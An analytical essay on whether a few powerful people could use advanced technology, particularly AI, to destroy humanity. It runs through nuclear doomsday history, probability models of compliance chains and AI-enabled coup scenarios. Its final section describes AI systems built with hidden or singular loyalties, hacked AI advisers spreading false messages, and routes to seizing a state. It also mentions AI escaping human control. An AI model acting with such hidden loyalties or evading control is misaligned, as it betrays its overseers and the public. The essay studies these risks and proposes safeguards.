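# Could a few powerful people use advanced technology to destroy humanity? The argument and the evidence

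## What the argument claims

Some writers on catastrophic risk hold that a few powerful people could use advanced technology to destroy humanity. The worry goes back to the early nuclear arms race. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived it because AI might help design new weapons and might do the work of the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation rulers have so far needed. The argument concerns both concentrated power, in which one person or a small group can make decisions that nobody else can block or reverse, and misuse, in which people cause harm by using a technology for a harmful end.

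### Where the idea comes from

In *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb*, a radio discussion by Bethe, Brown and colleagues (1950), the physicist Leo Szilard explained how a hydrogen bomb could kill everyone on earth. Ordinary hydrogen bombs would do this only in very large numbers. But a builder could add an element that becomes dangerously radioactive when it absorbs neutrons, and the resulting dust would settle over the whole planet within a few years. Szilard calculated that about five hundred tons of heavy hydrogen would be more than enough.

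Szilard then asked who would want such a thing, and answered that nobody has to want it. A country losing a long war could threaten to set the bombs off, and its enemy would hardly dare to keep fighting. The chemist Harrison Brown asked whether any nation would prefer universal death to defeat. Szilard said he did not know whether the Americans or the Russians would.

Ten years later Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, turned the possibility into a thought experiment. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which Air Force Magazine excerpted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), describes a device costing perhaps $10 billion whose only function is to destroy all human life. The device sits thousands of feet underground, and a computer linked to hundreds of sensors across the United States sets it off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country. The machine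 looks close to ideal as a deterrent to direct attack, but Kahn rejected it because a failure would kill too many people and leave nobody a chance to step in. Giving the trigger to human leaders instead of a computer did not make the machine acceptable to Kahn. He doubted that any Western government, or perhaps even the Soviet one, would pay billions "to give a few individuals this particular kind of life-and-death power".

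Kahn's thought experiment assumed a weapon that works and reaches everyone, with a computer in place of a chain of officers, so the main remaining question is whether anybody would build it. Kahn said he was surprised by how unanimously people found the machine unacceptable. Apart from moral and political revulsion, the main reason he gave was that the United States and the Soviet Union were both status quo powers with a great deal to lose. That is reassuring about those two governments in 1960, but it applies much less to Szilard's case of a leader who is already losing.

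In *Omnicide*, Daniel Ellsberg, who had helped draft American nuclear war plans in the 1960s, disputed Kahn's confidence that no such machine would exist. He held that the United States and Russia each have a real counterpart, made up of people, communications, plans and training as well as warheads. The title is the philosopher John Somerville's word for killing everyone.

With AI, attention moved from the weapon to the people who control it. In May 2023, a group of AI scientists and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that the signatories seemed to have an autonomous rogue agent in mind. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help would be far more likely to cause any harm such an agent might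 do, and much earlier. They added that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from people who used their control of it to accumulate power and wealth.

Lazar and colleagues stated early and clearly that the people who control AI are the larger danger, but they offered little argument that those people might cause human extinction. They asked why anyone should single out extinction at all, and gave more weight to inequality and to the loss of freedom under power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies. Their argument also relies heavily on the historical claim, which they assert without examining any cases.

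### The premises

Different writers supply different parts of the argument. In order, it runs as follows:

1. Weapons and other tools of mass harm grow more destructive over time.
2. Control over the most destructive of them can fall to very few people.
3. Those few people may need ever fewer helpers to use them.
4. Sooner or later, somebody in that position will be willing to use them on the largest scale.
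5. Use on that scale could kill everyone.

Conclusion: concentrated power over advanced technology could lead to human extinction.

The hydrogen bomb is the usual example given to support premise 1. The physicist Hans Bethe expected a version for use in war to be at least a hundred times as powerful as the atomic bombs of 1950. The premise also covers weapons that nobody has built. Similarly, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, some future invention could make the devastation of civilisation almost certain unless the world first changes how it governs itself.

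For premise 2, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes an extreme case in which almost all global power ends up with one country, one company or even one person.

Premise 3 is the newest part of the argument and the one where AI matters most. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Anyone running a project that large has to convince many people that the work is at least acceptable. An AI workforce might remove that need. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, apply the same reasoning to heads of state, who have always relied on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them. Loyal AI systems could weaken or displace that coalition. They could also make possible an AI-enabled coup, in which AI systems do work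 that would otherwise need many human supporters.

None of this is certain. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, lists several ways power might stay spread out. AI might not become powerful enough, or competitors might keep up with whoever is ahead. Someone seeking power might also hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn against them.

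Premise 4 depends heavily on the words "sooner or later", which hold only if the world has many rulers over a long time, or if the people who reach such positions are worse than average. 80,000 Hours gives two reasons to expect the latter: people prepared to seize power quite likely have other bad traits, and even well-meaning rulers lose their incentive to look after anyone else once their position is secure. These are decent reasons to expect tyranny, but they don't show that rulers would be willing to kill everybody, and 80,000 Hours itself describes its reasoning about these harms as brittle.

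The remaining premise, premise 5, is the step from an enormous crime to human extinction. It is a claim about physics, biology and geography, so evidence about the character of dictators cannot establish it.

### Will, means, compliance and reach

The premises describe trends. For an actual disaster of this kind, four things have to be true of the same ruler at the same time:

- Will: the ruler decides to cause mass death, or knowingly accepts a serious risk of it.
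- Means: the ruler controls weapons or other tools capable of killing on that scale.
- Compliance: all the people who must cooperate before the order takes effect do cooperate. These people form the compliance chain.
- Reach: the harm gets to everyone, including people on remote islands and in shelters.

A chain like this has a simple probability structure:

P(extinction by this route) = P(means) × P(will, given means) × P(compliance, given means and will) × P(reach, given the other three)

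If each of the four factors had a probability of one in ten, the product would be one in ten thousand. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how quickly a series of individually plausible steps becomes improbable. It matters just as much that each factor is estimated given the ones before it, because the factors are not independent. If ruthless people fight hardest for control of the weapons, the will to destroy humanity is more common among those who have the means than among people at large. An automated army provides both the means and the compliance. Multiplying four separate averages could therefore give an estimate that is far too low.

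*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a similar standard for arguments about AI disasters in general. It insists that each step from a first failure to a permanent outcome needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step is not evidence for the next.

Will is the link readers most easily misjudge, because it sounds like a wish to end the human race. Very few people seem to have that wish. *Who shapes global risk*, an essay that draws on Torres's framework for actors who do, notes that even most conventional terrorists are not among them. Rebels who want to free their country from a dictator gain nothing by destroying it. Most rulers also want things that require the world to survive.

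But a ruler can cause mass death without intending it, through a bluff that fails or a war that spreads. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) applies the legal doctrine of transferred intent to such cases. If someone means to kill some people and nearly everyone dies as a result, the paper counts the whole event as intentional. On that reading, the will link requires only a ruler who intends to kill many people and misjudges where the killing will stop. This is a much weaker requirement than intending to kill everyone, and history is more likely to provide evidence about it.

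Present-day rulers differ most from the imagined future ones in that they need other people to comply. In a passage that Magee quotes on The Health Care Blog, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that autocracies today can repress only as far as the people who carry out their orders are willing to go. Kahn assumed a computer that removed this limit.

### Terrorists, accidents and rogue AI

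Critch and Tsimerman sort AI-related killings of all or almost all humans into five classes: unintentional killings, and killings intended by states, by institutions, by individuals or by an AI system. The argument about rulers covers states, institutions and any individual who commands one.

A terrorist or lone attacker lacks a ruler's arsenal, budget and legal authority, and has to build or steal the means of attack. The remedies for the two threats differ and can conflict. 80,000 Hours observes that the risk of a catastrophic attack with biological weapons would be much lower if only one actor had access to dangerous capabilities, but that arrangement is the danger described in premise 2.

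Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) lists "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" as separate risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the list at length in his commentary, *On The Adolescence of Technology*. The main example of the first risk is terrorists, while the second concerns a dictator or rogue company that gains dominance over the world. The argument about rulers combines the kind of actor in the second risk with the outcome of the first, so evidence for either risk alone supports only half of the argument.

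Accidents are a separate matter because nobody directs the technology to a harmful end. Much of the literature on nuclear doomsday is about accidents. Ellsberg, for example, thought the most likely trigger since the end of the Cold War was an electronic false alarm or an accidental detonation. Some cases are hard to classify, though. In one scenario, leaders hard-code military "red lines" into drone fleets to look tough, and automatic counterattacks escalate until almost everyone is dead. Critch and Tsimerman, who describe the scenario, classify it as intentional killing by states, but others might reasonably call it an accident caused by the leaders' decision.

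The 2023 statement makes most people think of an AI system that seizes power for itself. Such a system acts against its users, whereas a misused one does what they ask. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the two as a dilemma: an AI that escapes human control could disempower humanity, while one that obeys would give a few people an unparalleled concentration of power, which plausibly nobody can be trusted with. People draw opposite lessons from the second possibility, so believing that humans are the problem does not by itself make anyone more worried. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers reason about AI risk, eight speakers on the optimistic side argued that the danger is human misuse instead of autonomous AI, while seven on the pessimistic side argued that concentrated AI power enables authoritarian control.

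### Mass death, extinction and permanent dictatorship

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, though there is no agreed figure for how large. Extinction is the death of every human being, including isolated survivors. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends.

Casualty records and the measured effects of weapons can show that a ruler might kill hundreds of millions of people, but not that one could cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a disaster that kills billions is not extinction if some people survive, and that survival is hard to rule out because human populations live far apart and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. Anyone claiming extinction has to explain what would kill the last survivors. Ellsberg, who was not inclined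 to play down the danger, expected nearly everyone to starve after a full nuclear war but still thought it unlikely to kill every human.

Looser definitions hide this gap. Critch and Tsimerman count the death of "almost all" humans as omnicide, and in one of their stories a robotics company releases lethal pathogens while keeping a vaccine for its own staff. Most people die, but the species survives. *USD500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk* discusses this kind of outcome. The distinction matters because people who kill on purpose usually plan to survive. Literal extinction would need a ruler who is suicidal or wrong about being safe.

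Assessing the risk of permanent dictatorship requires different evidence, about whether a regime could outlast foreign rivals, internal revolt and the death of its leader. A separate 80,000 Hours article on totalitarian rule that never ends divides the problem into whether such a regime would emerge, dominate much of the world and become entrenched. Its rough calculation puts the chance below 1% over about the next century. The economist Bryan Caplan has put the chance at 5% that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. Both figures are guesses, they cover different periods, and neither is an estimate of extinction. If anything, permanent dictatorship would make extinction less likely, since a dictator who wants to rule for ever has a strong reason to stay alive and keep some subjects.

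### Two objections

One objection is that some of the argument's four links may be much weaker than its supporters suppose, and that "extinction" may overstate what a ruler could do.

The other is that the argument, if it is right, favours acceleration, which means bringing about advanced AI sooner. Rulers with nuclear weapons already contribute to background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI, and on this view an earlier arrival might shorten humanity's exposure to it. A related argument is that if somebody is going to hold dominant power, the right country should get it first. This related argument is already part of American politics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which argues against racing, cites a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project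 to reach human-level AI, and President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

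## Probability models of few rulers and many rulers

Simple probability models can show how much protection reluctant subordinates give, and whether the world becomes safer when fewer people hold the worst weapons. The models need only assumptions about how the people involved behave, not historical data. The refusal rates and yearly chances in the worked examples are illustrative.

### How many people have to obey

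Suppose that k people must each act before a ruler's order takes effect, and that each refuses with probability d, whatever the others do. The order goes through only if nobody refuses:

P(order goes through) = (1 − d)^k

With a refusal rate of 5%, the order goes through about 36% of the time if the compliance chain has 20 people, and about 90% of the time if it has two. This arithmetic underlies the worry that rulers may need ever fewer helpers. Automation that cut the chain from 20 people to two would make the same order two and a half times as likely to take effect, even if the ruler and the two remaining people were no worse than before.

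The formula assumes that a refusal is final, but a ruler can often dismiss the officer who refuses and ask somebody else. If the ruler can try up to m candidates for each post, the order fails only when all m candidates for some post refuse, so its chance of success is (1 − d^m)^k. One spare candidate for each of the 20 posts raises that chance from 36% to 95%. Even if half of all officers would refuse, the chance rises from about one in a million with no spares to 53% with five candidates for each post and 85% with seven. Finding replacements takes time, so the ability to replace officers matters more for a months-long campaign of killing than for a missile launch that has to happen in minutes.

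The formula also assumes that people decide independently, and a long chain gives less protection when they don't. Officers in the same service have had the same training and hear the same account of the crisis, so they will tend to obey or refuse together. Suppose that nine times out of ten the order looks legitimate and each person refuses with probability 1%, while one time in ten it looks criminal and each refuses with probability 41%. The average refusal rate is still 5%, but the order now gets through a chain of 20 about 74% of the time. In the extreme case, where either everybody refuses or nobody does, it gets through 95% of the time, however long the chain is.

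One advantage of shared refusal is that a ruler cannot overcome it by replacing the people who refuse. If the whole officer corps refuses together half the time, no supply of spare officers can raise the ruler's chance above 50%. Whatever makes one copy of an AI system obey or refuse will probably have the same effect on the others, so twenty copies are closer to one link than to twenty. An AI workforce could therefore remove nearly all resistance or, if its developers had made it refuse such orders reliably, stop a ruler who had no human staff left. We would need experiments to measure actual refusal rates and learn which outcome is likelier.

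### When one person is enough

One refusal stops an order in a compliance chain, but many dangerous actions need only one willing person, however many others refrain. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this causes problems even when everyone means well.

In the model of the unilateralist's curse, N people can each take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value to the common good, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If each has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person misjudges it about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four people acts is about 50%. The most optimistic member decides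 for the whole group, and that member's error tends to be greater in larger groups.

One of the paper's examples is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Four governments are thought to have known it by the late 1970s, and all had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked it out and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

Bostrom and colleagues treat refusal as the reverse of the same problem. When any member of a group can "spoil" a project, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto, the group blocks too many good projects. An officer in a compliance chain can spoil an order in the same way, and everybody else should want a bias towards blocking when the order is to destroy cities.

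The paper's remedy fits this case badly. Its principle of conformity asks people in such situations to become less willing to act or to block alone, for example by deferring to a majority of those able to act. An officer who followed that rule in an obedient unit would obey. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a related objection about Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. One of their replies is that the vote could include outsiders. That would also support the officer's refusal, since the people in the target cities would get a vote, but it makes the principle much less definite.

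Critics also think that people apply the curse too broadly. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating it as a flaw in collective action as such. The original paper supports this objection by noting that a careful person who knows that others could have acted, and didn't, will demand stronger evidence before acting. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. A more basic problem with applying the model to rulers is that it assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good, so it describes scientists deciding whether to publish much better than it describes a dictator. The arithmetic of many independent chances still applies to rulers.

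### How the danger adds up over time

The same arithmetic applies to years. Call one ruler holding a sufficiently destructive weapon for one year a ruler-year. If each ruler-year carries a probability p of catastrophic use, then over n ruler-years:

P(at least one use) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. With nine rulers, a yearly probability of 0.1% each and a period of a century, n is 900 and the total probability is about 59%. With three rulers, it is about 26%. Reducing the number of rulers from nine to three therefore lowers the total unless each ruler's yearly probability more than triples.

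Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses this formula to estimate how long a civilisation is likely to last. Sotos, a physician and military officer, puts the number of people who could end civilisation with nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have an even chance of lasting another thousand years, each leader's probability of using the weapons could be no more than 0.035% a year, or about one in 2,900. This covers use for any reason, including accident, stupidity, mental illness and malice. Sotos assumes that people with this power act independently, that their number and their yearly probability of using the weapons stay constant, and that the first use ends civilisation.

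The independence assumption is the weakest of these, because a ruler is most likely to use nuclear weapons because of another ruler. If the danger comes from confrontations, it depends on the number of pairs of rivals. Nine rulers form 36 pairs, while three form only three. If the yearly danger is 0.025% for each pair, nine rulers again give about 59% over a century, but three give about 7% instead of 26%. Concentrating power then looks much safer, and a single world ruler would have no rival to fight. But counting pairs leaves out the fact that rivals also deter one another, and a single ruler would have nobody to fear.

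The risk also depends on whether the danger comes with each year of rule or with each new ruler. Suppose that one ruler in a hundred would use the weapon at the first opportunity and the rest never would. If nine posts change hands every ten years, 90 people come to power in a century, and the chance that at least one of them uses the weapon is again about 60%. If the same nine people stayed in power for the whole century, it would be about 9%. Long reigns lower the risk in this model because fewer people come to power. But they also mean that nobody can remove a bad ruler, and the people who manage to stay in power are hardly a random sample of possible rulers.

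The two formulas interact because a ruler's yearly danger, p, is the chance of giving the order multiplied by the chance that others carry it out. A shorter compliance chain therefore raises p. Suppose the 0.1% figure already reflects a chain of 20 people, each with a 5% chance of refusing. If power now passes from nine rulers to three, and automation cuts each chain to two people, the total over a century is about 53%, slightly below the original 59%. If each person's chance of refusing is 10%, the same change raises the total to about 87%, because the people removed by automation were more likely to refuse. In this example, concentration combined with automation can be worse than the old arrangement or concentration alone, even if no ruler's character changes.

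### A few rulers or many small groups

The main argument for concentrating control of a dangerous technology is that otherwise thousands of people may hold it. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) imagines 500 people with access to a doomsday button, each with a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them presses it within a decade is 99%, even though none of them wants to and they are a tiny fraction of a world population of ten billion.

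Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, gives a way to compare holders of a civilisation-ending technology when some are more dangerous than others. A holder three times as dangerous as normal counts as three normal holders, as long as no single holder's yearly probability of ending civilisation exceeds about 10%. Sotos supposes that a molecular biologist able to end civilisation has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. Civilisation would then have a median lifespan of 231 years with 3,000 such biologists and 23 years with 30,000.

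By this measure, a ruler who poses a 0.1% risk each year is as dangerous as 1,000 of these biologists, so restricting the weapon to three rulers reduces the danger only if more than 3,000 people would otherwise have it. If 100,000 people would have it, the restriction cuts the yearly risk from about 10% to 0.3%. If only 1,000 would, it triples the risk. The case for concentration therefore depends on how widely the technology would otherwise spread and how easy it would be to use.

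Nobody knows that number. As a rough upper guide, Sotos counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found almost 180,000 that appeared on five or more. Very few of those people, if any, could end civilisation today. But at the illustrative rates, 5% of them would pose as much risk as nine rulers, and the number of people with such skills can grow each year while the number of heads of state stays about the same. In Sotos's model, even 1% yearly growth in the number of holders would cut civilisation's expected lifetime from 600 years to about 190.

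Adding up dangers in this way also hides the differences between people. Torres compares a world of peaceful people, nearly all of whom have access to many doomsday weapons, with a world of psychopaths in which a quarter of the population has access to a single weapon. The second world is riskier, even though it has fewer weapons and fewer holders. Similarly, in an extreme case that Sotos describes, one holder who acquired the weapon in order to use it destroys civilisation at once, however harmless all the others are. A policy of concentration therefore has to keep ruthless people out of the few remaining positions as well as reduce the number of holders.

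### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis covers both sides of this trade-off. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Three features define that condition:

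- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far short of extinction. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

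Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment shows what many weak actors could do. He asks what would have followed if, after Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb had turned out to need only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No single person could have devastated civilisation, but hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, governments confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot.

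"Safe first strike" concerns a few powerful actors. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, which removed much of the temptation to attack first. Bostrom imagines a world in which missile submarines are easy to track, a nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a wide area, and nobody can detect a launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would survive fairly well, or believe it would, and each side would know the other had reached the same conclusion. As a partial precedent, Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period in the Cold War when the United States knew exactly where Soviet submarines were.

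In the accumulation formula, easy nukes raise the number of holders, while a safe first strike raises the yearly danger from each. Bostrom says that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear attack would be little cause for alarm if only one in a million such actors would choose to. They become alarming when circumstances give ordinary, self-interested leaders a reason to attack. The safe first strike is the more important half of the hypothesis for the argument about rulers, because it does not require a leader who is mad or unusually cruel.

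A small group is also easier to influence than a large one. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because a few such people could be enough. But a more peaceful attitude in two or three powerful states could greatly reduce the risk of a first strike.

### The remedy and its critics

Bostrom concludes that a general defence against both dangers would need extremely effective policing within states and strong governance above them. The paper illustrates the policing with a deliberately Orwellian example. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings in real time, and officers investigate anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would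 prohibit states from using the dangerous technology. For the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would serve as well as an international institution.

This remedy concentrates power more than any existing government does. Bostrom acknowledges this, calling a surveillance system held in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism" and a world government a single point of failure. Surveillance of citizens would also not stop one state from attacking another, and Bostrom thinks it might even make wars between states worse. In a footnote, he imagines rulers who, with AI police and robot workers, could kill much of their own population without facing revolt or economic collapse. He adds that such rulers would also have less reason to kill, since the police would keep them safe and automation would make them rich. This offers some reassurance about rulers who act out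 of self-interest, but not about rulers who hate part of their population.

Bostrom's main safeguard is to design the system so that it needs permission from several independent parties before it operates. This amounts to building a new compliance chain with the same weaknesses as the old one, since it works only if the parties really are independent and the ruler cannot replace them. Bostrom does not weigh any of this against the benefits, and he says explicitly that he is not giving an overall verdict. As a reason to act early, he says that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic.

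Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that a global surveillance state might fail to reduce existential risk and might even increase it, and that fast, broad technological progress can make a black ball less likely. Tabarrok adds that even if a pandemic weapon existed, surveillance would help only if governments used it to stop the pandemic and did no greater harm with it afterwards. Very good vaccines might stop the pandemic without surveillance. The objection to trusting governments is strong, but the vaccine alternative is less secure, since a vaccine has to exist and reach people before the disease does.

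The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but is reluctant to accept this cure. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) asks whether somebody could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a system very strongly guaranteed to detect catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now. Nielsen has no such design, but is hopeful because most surveillance systems developed with little outside oversight, so there are obvious improvements nobody has tried. Nielsen is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done, given how much they know about people. But courts, rival companies and elected governments constrain those organisations. A world authority would face weaker checks or none, so their record is poor evidence of how it would behave.

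### Where the inputs come from

Nielsen also points out that the hypothesis concerns all possible future technologies, so nobody can test it in the usual way. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even without stronger government. Many people hold this view without having argued for it. To show how badly a civilisation could misjudge its position, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of coated magnesium. Fire would be unknown there and seem impossible until somebody learned enough chemistry to start one that consumed everything.

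The yearly danger from existing rulers is easier to investigate because there is a record, though a short one. The nuclear-armed states have accumulated roughly 500 ruler-years since 1945 without an all-out nuclear attack. If p were 0.01%, the chance of no such attack in that time would be about 95%. It would be about 61% if p were 0.1% and about 8% if p were 0.5%, which is not low enough to rule out even that value. Over the next century, the chance of at least one such attack from nine rulers would be 9%, 59% or 99%, respectively. Scholars disagree just as widely. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but also cites Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the probability of war was always very low.

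Uncertainty about p makes the total less precise and also tends to lower it. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero or 0.2% for every ruler. The average is still 0.1%, but the total for nine rulers over a century falls from 59% to about 42%, because in half of the cases there is no danger. Using a single best guess for p therefore tends to overstate the total.

None of these calculations covers reach, meaning whether the harm would extend to everyone. Bostrom's threshold is 15% of the world's population. Sotos counts a civilisation as ended when it can no longer communicate with other stars, which humanity could not do for nearly all of its history. Sotos correctly notes that the same formula would work with extinction as the endpoint, but p would then have to be the yearly chance of an attack that kills everyone. That chance could be far smaller than the chance of nuclear war, or even zero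 for existing weapons.

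## Scenario studies of AI replacing the people a ruler needs

The length of the compliance chain is an input to probability models. To study how AI might shorten the chain, researchers write scenarios. They start from a few stated assumptions, usually about what AI will be able to do, and work forward to the outcome they fear. At each step they ask who could still stop it and why those people might fail. Researchers can also work backwards, as RAND researchers did when they started from human extinction and arrived at four conditions for it.

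A scenario can show that nobody has an obvious way to block some course of events and where a safeguard would do the most good, but not that the events are likely. Every added detail makes a story easier to believe but less probable, because one more thing has to happen as described. Scenarios are most useful when read as separate claims, some of which people can already check.

### Why even dictators depend on other people

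The most detailed study of this kind is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The paper starts from the fact that every ruler needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state, and a large workforce to pay for both. Any of these people can refuse, leak or strike, so they hold some power even in a dictatorship.

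Ordinary citizens have a similar but weaker hold on rulers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. Forethought compares the loss of that need to the "resource curse". Governments funded by oil or minerals often become less accountable because they don't depend on taxes from their citizens, and the same might happen to a government funded by taxes on AI companies.

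The AI in these scenarios is far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. It surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and persuasion, and it can control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought estimates that if such systems were as efficient as a human brain, a leading company could afford millions or billions of copies by 2030, and one copy might do a month's thinking in a day. Robots are further behind. The paper cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. A ruler could therefore probably replace analysts and planners well before troops.

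### Loyal machines and exclusive access

One of the three risk factors the paper names is an AI workforce with a "singular loyalty", meaning that it puts one leader's orders above everything else. Forethought does not expect such systems by default, since many people would scrutinise anything a government or army used. But leaders have real authority, and ordinary reasons to want obedient systems long before any of them thinks of a coup.

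In one vignette, a country in a tense stand-off rushes to buy AI-controlled robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants them to obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never decide which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. Nobody here has planned a coup, which makes the vignette more believable than most of the others.

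AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the institution that uses them while working for somebody else. In 2025 Forethought considered it very difficult to build a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing, but expected this to become easier once AI did most of the work of building AI and few humans were watching. Detection may also improve, and nobody knows whether it will improve faster than methods of hiding loyalties.

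Exclusive access, the other risk factor, is dangerous even if no army or ministry relies on AI. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI research speeds up, the internal models could become far more capable than the released ones. Most researchers at these companies can use the strongest models today because they need them for their work. If AI systems took over that work, access might shrink to a few executives and officials, who could demand unmonitored use, citing productivity or national security.

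These factors reinforce one another. For example, a head of state with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

### Routes to control of a state

A coup can succeed with little force. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters kept other units from intervening. Machines could therefore determine the outcome of a coup even if most of the army's soldiers were still human.

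The paper describes four ways to use military AI in a coup:

- A leader gives the order to systems whose command structure puts that leader first.
- Somebody outside the chain of command gives the order to systems with a hidden loyalty.
- Attackers hack many autonomous weapons at once, disabling some and taking over the rest.
- A company or an official secretly builds a new robot force.

All but the last of these scenarios require an army that has already deployed autonomous weapons widely. The last, the secret build-up, requires automated industry on a huge scale that the government either misses or tolerates, which is harder to achieve. In the paper's version, a company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots before the government moves to break it up. The chief executive then has the robots make an army of tiny drones. By the time it acted, the government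 would have ignored a great deal of warning.

AI could also help with conventional coups. In another vignette, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters win without replacing any soldiers with machines, because officers who would have decided separately all act on the same false message.

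Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration describes a scenario without a coup. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, automates AI research, and the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but don't need to, because their systems draft most proposals and filter the information everyone else receives.

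This story depends on almost everybody, including rival politicians with strong reasons to look, failing to notice for six years. Hadshar answers that wealth, control of information and seizures of power reinforce one another, so that each makes the next harder to resist. According to the profile, experts disagree about which of the three matters most.

### Safeguards

Forethought proposes three safeguards, which are rules about what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider spread of power over AI. The rules would go into contracts between AI companies and governments, and into model specs, which describe how developers want their systems to behave. They would require AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or build hidden loyalties into AI systems. Forethought also says that no individual should command enough military AI to stage a coup.

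For weapons, the paper suggests splitting control among many lower-ranking officers, or requiring several senior people to approve orders, perhaps with a court able to veto them. More speculatively, it suggests barring fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. It also recommends a human-controlled off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. Such measures would put people back into the chain that carries out orders, after automation had removed them.

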